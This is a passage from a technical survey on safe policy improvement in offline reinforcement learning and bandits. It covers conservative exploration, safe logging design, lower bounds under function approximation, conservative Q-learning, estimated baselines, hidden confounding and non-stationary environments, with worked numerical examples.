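|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Yahoo Webscope | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Istella-s | 0.64 | 0.60 |

SEA avoided a loss on Istella-s but missed improvements on the other two datasets. Jagerman and colleagues also tested a version that compares plain estimates instead of confidence bounds, which also never fell below the baseline and often improved faster. The baselines were easy to beat because they had learned from only 1% or 0.1% of the training data. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how much the bounds would protect performance when the baseline is stronger.

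### Protecting the running total

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, allow an algorithm to try options that may be worse than the baseline, provided that its total reward stays high enough. The setting is a multi-armed bandit, which has a set of actions, or "arms", but no contexts. If the default arm has a mean reward μ₀, the expected reward of the chosen arms must satisfy

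μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t for every t,

where α is the share of reward that the user is willing to lose. The difference between the two sides is the algorithm's budget.

Conservative UCB starts each round by finding the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. It then calculates a lower bound on what the budget would be after playing that arm. If this bound is at least zero, it plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the default, which adds αμ₀ to the budget.

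Suppose the shop treats its baseline as the default arm, with a known value of 0.512, and accepts α = 0.1. Each visitor who gets the baseline adds 0.051 to the budget. With no information about C, the algorithm must allow for a success rate of zero, so one trial uses 0.461 of the budget and requires nine baseline visitors. The lower bound on C's success rate from the 1,000 rows is 0.311, so with that bound a trial uses at most 0.150 and requires three baseline visitors. The shop could therefore show C to about one visitor in four, instead of one in a hundred.

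Because the rule does not require each new arm to be safe, the budget after 9,000 baseline visitors would allow 1,000 consecutive visitors to buy nothing. An organisation that cares about annual revenue might accept this, but one that cannot tolerate a bad week would need a different constraint.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round and the regret is at most of order

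√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀).

Regret is the total shortfall relative to always playing the best arm, n is the number of rounds, K is the number of alternative arms, and L is a logarithmic term. An ordinary UCB algorithm has regret of order √(nKL), and the constraint adds a separate term to this. A simpler method, which builds up the whole budget before exploring, multiplies the usual regret by about 1/(αμ₀) instead of adding to it. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on their worst-case rate by more than logarithmic factors. In simulations with a default arm worth 0.5 and a best arm worth 0.6, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as the unconstrained algorithm.

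*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) notes that conservative exploration methods often play the baseline for a very long time before they explore. The paper suggests playing other arms already known to be safe, since these can both add to the budget and provide information. It also considers checking the constraint only at set checkpoints, so that the algorithm has time to recover from poor choices.

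### Designing a safe logging policy

Many organisations can't update a policy after every decision. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, design a fixed logging policy to run for a set period. The policy must retain a chosen share of the baseline's value while giving the least likely action as high a probability as possible.

If nothing is known about the rewards, any action might be the only one that earns a reward. To retain 90% of the baseline's value in every case, the logging policy must give each action at least 90% of its baseline probability. It can use the remaining 10% for exploration. A common practice is to spread this evenly over all actions. Zhu and Kveton instead use *water-filling*, which raises the lowest probability until it equals the next lowest, then raises both together, and so on. They prove that no other safe policy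 gives its least likely action a higher probability.

In the shop, water-filling starts with probabilities of 0.81, 0.081 and 0.009. It uses 0.072 of the free probability to bring C level with B, then splits the remaining 0.028 between them. With confidence intervals for the rewards, a linear program can allow more exploration, because good results from some actions can make up for reducing the probability of others. The last row of the table uses the joint Hoeffding intervals from the first 1,000 rows.

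| Logging policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Best safe mixture with uniform choice | 0.810 | 0.129 | 0.061 |
| Water-filling | 0.810 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Optimal design with the intervals | 0.625 | 0.187 | 0.187 |

All of these policies retain at least 90% of the baseline's value, provided, for the last one, that the intervals hold. For a baseline worth 0.512, this allows a loss of about 0.05. The next 1,000 visitors would produce about 10 rows for C under the baseline, 95 under water-filling, and 187 under the last design. At the observed success rates, sales per visitor would rise to 0.538 under water-filling and 0.575 under the last design.

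Zhu and Kveton bound the importance-sampling error for all policies at once by a quantity proportional to g/√n, where g is 1 divided by the smallest action probability. Water-filling reduces g in the shop from 100 to about 10.5, and the bound falls by the same factor. The standard error for "always C" falls only by a factor of about three, because it is roughly proportional to √g.

When there are many actions, Zhu and Kveton assume that rewards are a linear function of known features. In tests with 100 actions, on random problems and on images of handwritten digits, this version satisfied the safety constraint and led to better final choices than mixing with uniform exploration. They also apply the design repeatedly in an online algorithm, which has regret of the same order as Conservative UCB up to logarithmic factors. The number of policy changes grows only with the logarithm of the number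 of rounds.

### Large catalogues, new actions and sequences

Giving every action a reasonable probability wastes data when there are thousands of actions. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items in which the policy to be evaluated recommended only the ten best. A logging policy that chose among the ten items with the highest noisy estimates needed 1,000 observations to match the accuracy of 100,000 from uniform logging. However, such a narrow logging policy may leave out items that the policy to be evaluated would recommend.

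If the analyst knows nothing about the new policy or the rewards, uniform logging minimises the worst-case error. If both are known and each reward is 0 or 1, the best logging probability is proportional to

π(a|x)√r(x,a),

where π is the policy to be evaluated and r(x,a) is the action's success rate. This can give a more accurate estimate than running π itself, and also earn more reward while collecting the data. If the log has to serve several candidates, the root of their average squared probability replaces π(a|x). To evaluate both "always A" and "always B" at the observed success rates, the shop would show A to 48% of visitors and B to 52%. Unlike Diverse Exploration, this design requires the analyst to know the likely candidates in advance. It also has no constraint that protects the baseline's value.

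New actions are harder, because the log contains no data on them. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) simulates a film recommender with 800 existing films and 200 new ones. Its first method, Safe OPG, trains a policy while requiring a lower bound on the policy's value to exceed 95% of the logging policy's estimated value. Safe OPG almost always met this requirement but hardly ever recommended a new film. The bound uses importance weights, so it assigns zero reward to each recommendation of a new film.

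Their second method, DEPSUE, spreads exploration over a few deployments. If early deployments perform better than required, later ones can use the accumulated margin to try more new films. This margin is similar to the budget in conservative bandits, but the policy changes far less often. Kiyohara and colleagues report that DEPSUE explored new actions on semi-synthetic and real data without violating the safety constraint.

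For sequential decisions, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) introduces COX-Q, which explores optimistically while limiting a safety cost separate from reward, both during data collection and after deployment. This suits tasks where the designer can measure danger directly, but a policy can stay within the cost limit and still earn less reward than the baseline.

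## Do the guarantees survive when states are too many to count?

The theorem behind SPIBB and the bounds for pessimistic value iteration depend on how often each state-action pair appears in the log. But a robot's joint angles are real numbers, so its log almost never contains the same state twice. Every count is then 0 or 1, and with a threshold of 2, SPIBB would return the baseline however long the log was. To learn from such a log, a method has to generalise between similar states, usually by replacing the table of values with a linear model or a neural network that computes Q(s,a) from features of the state and action.

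Errors are harder to track in a network than in a table. With a table, the analyst knows how many rows support each estimate. A network's estimates all share the same parameters, so fitting rows from one region can change the value of an action that the log never contains. One badly fitted parameter can raise the values of many states together, so their errors are no longer separate. Value iteration may also fail to converge. With a table, each round multiplies the largest gap between the estimates and the solution by at most γ, but with a fitted function that gap can grow.

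### Realisability and completeness

Theorems about fitted value functions usually assume *realisability*, *completeness* or both. The guarantees for ATAC, the game between a policy and a critic, also rest on these conditions. Realisability means that the class of functions contains the true value function, either for the best policy or, more strongly, for every policy. Completeness means that applying one step of the value equation to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class.

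A model with a single parameter w might assign a value of w to one state and 2w to another. If the true value of both states is 1, realisability fails because no w fits both. The least-squares fit is w = 0.6, which gives values of 0.6 and 1.2, and more data will not improve it.

Now suppose that there are no rewards, the first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. Both true values are 0, which the model represents with w = 0, so realisability holds. But one step of the value equation gives both states the value 2γw, and the model cannot represent two equal values unless they are zero, so completeness fails. If the log has equally many rows from each state, each round of fitting multiplies w by 1.2γ. At γ = 0.95 this factor is 1.14, so any initial error grows about 14-fold in 20 rounds, even with unlimited, noiseless data.

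A larger function class can make this worse. In this example, a class that contains only w = 0 is complete, but adding w = 1 breaks completeness. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes that a richer class can violate completeness more severely, whereas enlarging a class never breaks realisability.

### Good coverage and a correct value function are not enough

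Realisability and good coverage of the features are enough to learn a linear model efficiently in ordinary prediction, but Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that they are not enough for sequential decisions. With d features, their example has d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. The log contains only ordinary states, but every policy visits only special states. The log still covers every direction in feature space because the special state's features are a combination of the ordinary ones. Because values are linear in the features, the special state's value is √(d/2) times the average value of one action across the ordinary states, so any error grows by that factor at every step.

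With d = 8 and ten steps, the errors double ten times, a factor of 1,024. The final rewards in the log are +1 or −1 and average either 0 or 1/1,024. The policy is worth 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of a million rows, or a trillion with twenty steps.

This log would not count as good coverage for a table-based method, because it never contains the states that matter. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound under a stricter condition, *concentrability*, which limits how much more often any policy can visit a state-action pair, at any step, than that pair appears in the log.

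In the example, the first of two actions pays a known amount. The second leads to one of a hidden group of intermediate states, each of which leads to a reward with probability α. The log also contains decoy intermediate states that no policy can reach. In one version, half of the intermediate states belong to the hidden group and α is 1/4. In the other, a quarter belong to it and α is 1/2. The decoys' transitions differ between the versions so that a row from a random intermediate state has the same distribution of outcomes in both. Yet the second action is worse than the first when α is 1/4 and better when α is 1/2. A learner can tell the versions apart only by recognising the same intermediate state in several rows, which seldom happens when there are far more states than rows.

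The table sets out the assumptions. S is the number of states, H the number of steps, and all the rows are independent draws.

| | Wang and colleagues | Foster and colleagues, arbitrary log | Foster and colleagues, log from a mixture of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value functions | Linear in d known features, for every policy | A class of two functions contains every policy's | The same |
| Coverage | Smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance is 1/d, the highest possible | No reachable pair is more than 16 times as frequent as in the log | The same with a limit C of at least 64 |
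| Task | Evaluate a given policy to within a constant error | Find a near-optimal policy, with γ above 1/2 | The same |
| Rows needed, up to constants | (d/2)^H | S^(1/3) | The smallest of S^(1/3)/(ln S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)) |

These theorems show that there are problems no method can solve, but not that most problems are like this. Foster and colleagues point out that concentrability and realisability are enough when transitions are deterministic. Wang and colleagues show that a policy can be evaluated if completeness holds and the data cover the features well, or if the logged data are close enough to what that policy would produce. Without completeness, their bound on the squared error contains the product of the mismatch factors at all the steps. Over twenty steps, that product is about 7 if each factor is 1.1, and about a trillion if each is 4.

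The lower bounds also do not rule out safe policy improvement, because a method can always return the baseline. If the baseline takes the first action in the example of Foster and colleagues, keeping it is safe, but we cannot tell from a small log whether switching would help. Similarly, ATAC needs completeness only to compete with policies other than the behaviour policy.

Zhou (2023), in *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration*, gives a regret guarantee that requires realisability but no condition on coverage or completeness. The method requires various weighted averages of the Bellman error, the mismatch between a value and its one-step update, to be close to zero. It doesn't square the errors, because when outcomes are random, even a correct value can have a positive squared error. If an action leads to states worth 0 and 1 with equal probability, its correct value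 before discounting is 0.5, but the squared error is 0.25 in every row. The lower bounds still apply to this method, so on those hard problems its guarantee must allow a large loss unless the log is very long.

### Similarity in place of counts

SPIBB-DQN, the neural version of baseline bootstrapping, replaces exact counts with *pseudo-counts*. Laroche and colleagues compute the pseudo-count of an action in a state by summing max(0, 1 − distance) over all logged rows with the same action, where distance is measured between the row's state and the state in question. Ten rows at a distance of 0.3 therefore count as seven observations, and so do 140 rows at a distance of 0.95, although the more distant rows may be poor evidence about that state.

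The method builds on DQN, which trains a network to predict Q(s,a) by fitting it to a target for each logged transition. The ordinary target is the observed reward plus γ times the highest predicted value in the next state s′. SPIBB-DQN uses

r + γ Σ_{rare a′} π_b(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) + γ [Σ_{other a′} π_b(a′|s′)] × max_{other a′} Q(s′,a′).

An action now counts as rare if its pseudo-count is below N_∧. In the earlier example with four actions, the value of the next state is 3.0 under this rule and 4 under ordinary DQN, which treats the estimate for a rare action like any other.

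Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB-DQN on a simulated helicopter with two position coordinates, two velocities and nine combinations of thrust. The helicopter starts near one corner of a square and should leave the square close to the opposite corner. The final reward ranges from −1 to 10, and flying too fast ends the run with a reward of −1. The baseline was a partly trained DQN policy that chose its actions with some randomness.

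The experiment used 20 logs of each size (10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions), with 15 networks trained on each log for every threshold, giving 300 runs per setting. Ordinary DQN was significantly worse than the baseline on average, with a mean of about −0.5 on the smallest logs. Its 10%-CVaR, the average over the worst 30 runs, was the lowest score possible in the task. SPIBB-DQN had a higher mean than the baseline at thresholds of 1 or more, and a higher 10%-CVaR at thresholds of 8 or more. Penalising rewards for rare actions, which had worked well on the grid after tuning, raised DQN's scores only slightly and left them far below the baseline's.

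This is good evidence that copying the baseline also helps a neural network, but the evidence for safety is empirical. Laroche and colleagues prove that the modified target leads to the same Q-values as tabular SPIBB when there are finitely many states. Their theorem does not cover a network's approximation errors or the use of pseudo-counts, and they state no failure probability for a threshold of 8. They also found the safe thresholds by evaluating the policies in the simulator. The 300 runs came from only 20 logs, so they measure variation between training runs better than variation between logs. Two unlucky logs could account for all of the worst 30 runs.

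### Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the pessimism into the training of the value function. Their method, CQL, minimises

½ E[(Q(s,a) − y)²] + α E[ ln Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − Σₐ μ̂(a|s) Q(s,a) ],

where y is the usual learning target and μ̂ gives the observed frequency of each action. The first term fits the data. In the second, the logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so minimising it lowers actions that look unusually good. The final sum raises the actions in the log. An action with a high estimate and no supporting data is only pushed down.

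For the theory, Kumar and colleagues use a closely related penalty. With a table of values, it amounts to choosing the policy with the highest value in the estimated model, minus α/(1−γ) times the average over visited states of

D(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [π(a|s)/μ̂(a|s) − 1].

D is zero when the policy matches the log. In the shop it is 0.11 for "always A" and 99 for "always C". With α = 0.05, the best policy under this penalty is the one ATAC returned at β = 10, which shows A to 79% of visitors. With a single context, the two methods agree whenever β = 1/(2α), as long as no probability reaches zero. The penalty depends on the proportions in the log but not on its length, so the user has to lower α as the data grow.

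The safe-improvement theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at least that of μ̂ minus

ζ = 2 [C_r/(1−γ) + γR_max C_T/(1−γ)²] × E[ √( A(D(s)+1) / N(s) ) ] − (estimated gain).

N(s) is the number of rows for state s, A is the number of actions, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The constants C_r and C_T depend on δ and cover errors in the rewards and transitions, respectively. For the shop's policy at δ = 0.05, taking C_r from Hoeffding's inequality gives a tolerance of about 0.17. The joint intervals bounded the same policy's loss at 0.016, because the uncertainty it shares with the baseline cancels.

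The theorem does not carry over to the neural version. In a continuous problem N(s) is at most 1, and μ̂ gives probability 1 to the single logged action in each state. D is then infinite for any policy that ever takes a different action, and the bound guarantees nothing. The implementation avoids this by generalising between states, which the theorem does not cover. It also takes gradient steps instead of finding the exact maximum, and it sets α by automatic tuning or by hand, not from δ. Kumar and colleagues extend another of their results, that the estimated value of a policy lies below its true value, to linear models and to a simplified theory of neural networks. That result is not enough to show that the policy beats the baseline.

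In the 2020 benchmarks, CQL often scored far higher than earlier methods. On hopper data that mixed random and expert behaviour, it scored 110.5, compared with 11.1 for the best alternative. The results, which are averages of four runs, also include failures. On the "pen, cloned" dataset, the two versions of CQL scored 39.2 and 40.3, while a policy that imitated the log scored 56.9, so imitation would have been the better choice there for an organisation that wanted to maintain its existing performance.

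### Stopping after one improvement

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler method, which estimates the behaviour policy's value function and uses that estimate to improve the policy once, while staying close to the logged actions. Most other methods go on to estimate the new policy's value function, improve the policy again, and repeat.

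With an exact value function, one step of policy improvement cannot make the policy worse than the baseline. In the formula behind the repaired version of Soft-SPIBB, the gain over the baseline is a sum over states, and each term is non-negative if the new policy shifts probability toward actions with higher baseline Q-values. In practice the values must be estimated, but the first step needs only the baseline's values, and the baseline produced the log. A second step needs the values of the new policy, which did not produce the log, so the errors that Wang and colleagues describe can build up.

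The table shows D4RL scores for three algorithms that improve the policy in the same way. The multi-step version trains fully before each new step, and the iterative version alternates small updates. Each score is an average over ten training runs.

| Dataset | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
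| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| Half-cheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trace the losses from repetition to two causes. As the policy moves away from the log, less of the data is relevant to it, so its value is harder to estimate. Repeated optimisation on the same data also exploits the same errors again and again. If ε(s,a) is the error at each pair and stays the same for every policy, then

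Q̂^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) + E_π[ ε(s₀,a₀) + γε(s₁,a₁) + γ²ε(s₂,a₂) + … ].

The errors act like extra rewards. At γ = 0.95, an error of 0.1 in a state where the policy can remain forever adds 2 to the estimate, and each new step moves the policy further towards such states. In the paper's example, a grid has one state with a reward of 1 and many bad states with noisy rewards averaging −0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the log contains one visit to each of fifty bad states, about three of them will look better than the good one.

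To separate the two causes, they trained new value functions on fresh data from the behaviour policy. The squared error still tended to grow as the policy moved away from the logged data, but the systematic overestimation disappeared, so reusing the same data had caused it.

Repetition helped when the data came from a random policy. Such data cover more actions, which reduces the errors, and a random policy's own values carry little information about distant rewards. But adding surprisingly few medium-policy trajectories to the random half-cheetah data put the one-step method ahead.

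The results come with no confidence level. The researchers chose among six settings for each algorithm by running the policies in the simulator, and they had no theorem showing when one step beats several. Even the one-step method relies on the network's estimates for actions that the behaviour policy rarely took.

### Several small steps against one critic

Choi, Cho and Hong returned to this question in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (September 2026). They started from TD3+BC, a method that trains a policy to score well with a learned value function, the critic, while penalising its distance from the logged actions. A larger budget T allows larger changes. They trained K policies side by side, with K up to four, and gave each a budget of T/K. The first policy stays close to the logged actions, and each later one stays close to its predecessor. The user deploys only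 the last.

Several short steps can reach policies that no single step can. In the paper's two-dimensional example, a single step of size h from the point (1, 1) ends at (1/(1+h), 1/(1+2h)), while two steps of size 1 end at (1/4, 1/9). A single step needs h = 3 to reach a first coordinate of 1/4, but its second coordinate is then 1/7 instead of 1/9.

The experiments covered 18 budgets on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, with four training runs for each setting. The table gives the mean score for each range of budgets.

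| Policies in the chain | T up to 1.5 | Above 1.5, up to 10 | Above 10, up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TD3+BC) | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 |
| 3 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 |

The number of steps hardly mattered with small budgets, but splitting larger budgets across several steps prevented many failures. Above T = 1.5, the average score for TD3+BC fell below 20 in 54% of the combinations of dataset and budget, compared with 25% for chains of four steps. A wider range of workable settings helps a user who has only a log and cannot tune T in a simulator. But the researchers chose these ranges of T after seeing the results, and choosing T on two of the simulated robots gave mixed results on the third.

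The cause of the gain is also uncertain. A control experiment kept every later policy close to the first one instead of to its predecessor. It did better than the proposed method on some datasets and worse on others, and scored 0.73 points higher on average. Splitting the budget also makes the first policy more cautious, and that policy supplies the actions for the critic's learning targets. With policies that chose actions with some randomness, longer chains collapsed on two expert datasets where a single step still did well.

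These results are compatible with those of Brandfonbrener and colleagues because the two papers repeat different steps. In the chain, the later policies never enter the critic's targets, so their mistakes cannot feed back into the estimated values. Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on improvement, but it subtracts twice the critic's error and assumes that the critic stays fixed. The bound is not a safe-improvement guarantee, because it applies to an objective averaged over logged states rather than to the value of running the policy, and because the method does not limit the critic's error to a known amount.

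### Guarantees in 2026

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines conservative values with learning targets that span several logged steps. Ordinary targets use one logged reward and estimate the rest, while these use more of the rewards the behaviour policy earned. This pulls the learned values towards that policy's own and reduces excessive pessimism. Kim and Oh state that their method performs at least as well as the behaviour policy and has near-optimality guarantees, and they report consistent gains over single-step methods on D4RL. Since the lower bounds hold for every algorithm, near-optimality from a modest log must still depend on more than coverage and realisability.

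A held-out test needs neither realisability nor completeness, because its proof does not depend on how the candidate was trained. It is therefore suitable for language models, which have too many possible prompts and answers to count. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, use a held-out test for harm. Passing it does not show that the new model is more helpful than the original.

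## What happens when the log breaks the assumptions?

A held-out test can reject a candidate policy that looked good only by chance, but it cannot correct errors in how the log relates decisions to outcomes, because the training and held-out data share those errors. Collecting more data of the same kind makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### When nobody recorded the baseline

SPIBB copies the baseline's action probabilities, but medical records show what doctors did, not how likely they were to do it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* replaces each unknown probability with a frequency from the log,

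π̂_b(a|s) = N(s,a) / N(s),

and gives all actions equal probability in states that the log does not contain. SPIBB or Soft-SPIBB then runs as usual.

If the original method has tolerance ζ and failure probability δ, the version with an estimated baseline has failure probability δ + 2δ′ and tolerance

ζ + (2R_max/(1−γ)) × √( (3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) ).

Here N is the number of trajectories, not rows, because later states in a trajectory depend on earlier ones. Raising the count threshold does not shrink the added term. If it did, an analyst could pretend that an optimal policy had produced an empty log and get a guarantee of matching that policy.

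For the shop's log with δ′ = 0.05, the added tolerance is about 0.20, which is far larger than the real error. At the observed success rates, using frequencies from 1,000 rows instead of the true probabilities changes the baseline's value by only about 0.001. The proof is also partly informal, because it treats the estimated policy as if it had generated the log that the analyst used to estimate it.

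The researchers ran each setting 250,000 times in small random environments. SPIBB had a slightly higher average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. On small logs, its worst runs were worse with the estimated baseline, but this difference had largely disappeared at around 100 trajectories.

Estimating the baseline hurt performance more in the helicopter task, where states are continuous and a neural network had to learn the baseline from examples. The true baseline scored 2.27. The table shows how often each method beat that score over 1,000 logs, and the score that 99% of its runs exceeded.

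| Method | Beat baseline, 3,000 rows | 99% exceeded | Beat baseline, 10,000 rows | 99% exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 93% | 1.90 | 99% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58% | 1.43 | 97% | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99% | 2.31 | 100% | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76% | 1.71 | almost 100% | 2.47 |
| Reward penalty, no baseline | 1% | −0.99 | 88% | 0.23 |

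With 3,000 rows, the imitation scored only 1.47, so a policy could improve on it and still be worse than the real baseline. An estimated baseline is much better than none, but an organisation should record its propensities if it can.

### When the log leaves out a cause

Suppose doctors give a treatment mainly to severe cases, and the log does not record severity.

| Patients | Number | Treated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
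|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1,000 | 800 | 40% | 30% |
| Mild | 1,000 | 200 | 90% | 80% |

The treatment raises recovery by ten percentage points among both very ill and less ill patients. But in the log, 500 of the 1,000 treated patients recovered, compared with 700 of the 1,000 untreated ones. The treatment looks harmful because most of the patients who received it were very ill. If a second hospital that treats everyone relied on this log, it would expect recovery to rise by 20 points if it stopped the treatment, when recovery would actually fall from 65% to 55%.

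Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, limit how strong such a hidden cause can be. Let ẽ be the probability of the logged treatment given the recorded information, and e its probability given also the outcome that this treatment would produce for the patient. The sensitivity parameter Γ limits the ratio of their odds:

1/Γ ≤ [e/(1−e)] / [ẽ/(1−ẽ)] ≤ Γ.

At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding, and larger values allow more. In the example, ẽ is 0.5, so its odds are 1. Of the 700 patients who would not recover with treatment, 500 received it, so their odds of treatment are 2.5, and the ratio of the two odds is also 2.5. The other ratios are closer to 1, so Γ = 2.5 is large enough to cover the confounding in the example.

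The inverse propensity of each row can then lie anywhere between

1 + (1/ẽ − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/ẽ − 1),

or between 1.4 and 3.5 here, instead of being exactly 2. The method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case gain over the baseline across all weights in these ranges, after normalising the weights within each treatment group. This is the objective of Petrik and colleagues with uncertain propensities in place of uncertain transitions.

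In the worst case for stopping treatment, treated patients get a weight of 3.5 if they recovered and 1.4 if they did not, which raises the treated recovery rate to 71%. Weighting untreated patients in the opposite direction lowers their recovery rate to 48%. Stopping could therefore reduce recovery by 23 percentage points, so the second hospital keeps treating everyone. It would stop only if it set Γ below about 1.53. A hospital that treated nobody would also keep its policy at Γ = 2.5, because the logged data would still be consistent with the treatment being harmful. The method prevents a harmful change here, but it does not show that the treatment works.

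Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true loss relative to the baseline is at most its worst-case estimate plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. As with Petrik and colleagues' method, this estimate is never positive if the policy class contains the baseline. The theorem assumes that Γ is large enough, outcomes are bounded, the policy class has limited complexity, and every patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. More data shrinks the sampling error but not the range of weights that Γ allows.

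Kallus and Zhou tested the robust method on hormone replacement therapy. An observational study had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but the parallel clinical trial stopped early because heart disease rose among treated women. They learned policies from the records of 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, with an artificial benefit added for treatment. When this benefit was moderate, standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better than treating nobody for some values of Γ. When the benefit was large enough that almost everyone should receive treatment, the robust method was too cautious and standard weighting did better.

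To choose Γ, an analyst can omit each recorded variable in turn and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If omitting age changes the odds by a factor of at most 1.5, then Γ = 1.5 allows for a hidden cause about as influential as age. The analyst still has to judge whether a stronger hidden cause exists.

Newer methods are less conservative. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that Kallus and Zhou's bound is loose and derive exact formulas for the worst case. In the example, normalising the weights has the same effect as letting some of them fall outside their permitted range. Without that slack, the worst-case loss from stopping treatment at Γ = 2.5 is 16 points instead of 23. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also extends its bounds to improvement over a baseline. In its simulations,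 its estimator remained robust as confounding grew, unlike Kallus and Zhou's.

Jin and colleagues applied their method to two American programmes. For job training, a standard method would have enrolled nearly everyone, while theirs became more selective as they allowed for more confounding, favouring people with more education but lower earnings. For the preschool programme Head Start, the standard method would have enrolled no children, while theirs gave priority to those with lower family incomes and less educated mothers. Allowing for hidden confounding can therefore change a recommendation, but these applications don't show which recommendation is right, because nobody observed the outcomes of following either one.

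### When the baseline never tries the alternative

Many public rules are deterministic. Suppose a clinic gives a drug to every patient with a risk score of 4 or more and to nobody else. The log contains no direct evidence of how patients with a score of 3 would do on the drug. Any recovery rate from 0 to 100% fits the data equally well, no matter how many patients the log contains. Importance weighting fails because the propensity is zero.

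An assumption about how much outcomes vary with the score can narrow this range. If 60% of treated patients recover at a score of 4, and this rate changes by at most 5 percentage points per point of score, then at least 55% would recover at a score of 3. If 50% of patients with a score of 3 recover without the drug, the clinic can safely lower its threshold to 3. If the rate could change by 15 points, the lower limit would be 45%, and the clinic should keep its rule.

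*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general method. The method finds all outcome functions that fit the assumption and confidence limits from the data, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over those functions. If the true function is among them and the policy class contains the baseline, the new policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error. The allowance for that error can be large. For 1,891 cases and δ = 0.05, one of its two terms alone is 0.56 times the largest possible utility.

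They applied the method to a risk assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, see when deciding on release before trial. The assessment flags arrestees with at least 4 points as being at raised risk of violent crime. An experiment with 1,891 cases randomised whether the judge saw the assessment, but not the flag itself. The data could therefore show the effect of a flag only at 4 points or more, and the effect of no flag only below 4.

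Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that these effects change gradually with the number of points. They set the maximum change per point to three times the largest difference between neighbouring estimates, which gave 0.047 without a flag and 1.3 with one. The second limit is so loose that the data say almost nothing about flagging more people. At 80% confidence, the method recommended the following:

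- If a violent crime costs between 1 and 11 times as much as a flag, raise the threshold from 4 to 6. This would remove 95% of the flags.
- If it costs 11 times as much or more, keep the threshold at 4.

This relationship between cost and threshold held when Ben-Michael and colleagues varied the confidence level and the multiple used to set the limits. A flag matters mainly because it may lead a judge to require cash bail. When they assigned the cost to the judge's bail decision instead of the flag, they found no change they could support with any statistical confidence, because the assessment had little effect on judges or arrestees.

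They also tried to improve the table that recommends cash bail or release on a signed promise. This time they assumed additivity, meaning that the effects of two risk scores add up. But the table always recommends bail if either score is above 4, so even under this assumption the log could not show the effect of leniency at those scores. At the other scores, there were too few cases. The method kept the existing table unless they counted a violent crime as no worse than a bail recommendation.

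### When the environment changes

Suppose that over ten months offer A's success rate falls steadily from 60% to 42%, while B's rises from 41% to 50%. A averages 51% and B averages 45.5%, so with enough logged visitors, a standard test would support switching a shop from B to A. But if the trends continue, A will sell to 40% of visitors in the eleventh month and B to 51%, so the switch would lower the shop's success rate by 11 points instead of raising it by 5.5. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes trends and seasonality as always at play in marketing.

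Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, test a forecast of each policy's value instead of its past average. Their method, SPIN, has five steps:

1. Divide the log into a training set for finding a candidate and a test set.
2. For each past episode in the test set, use importance sampling to estimate how the candidate would have performed. Do the same for the baseline.
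3. Fit a curve through each policy's estimates over time and extend it to the future episode of interest.
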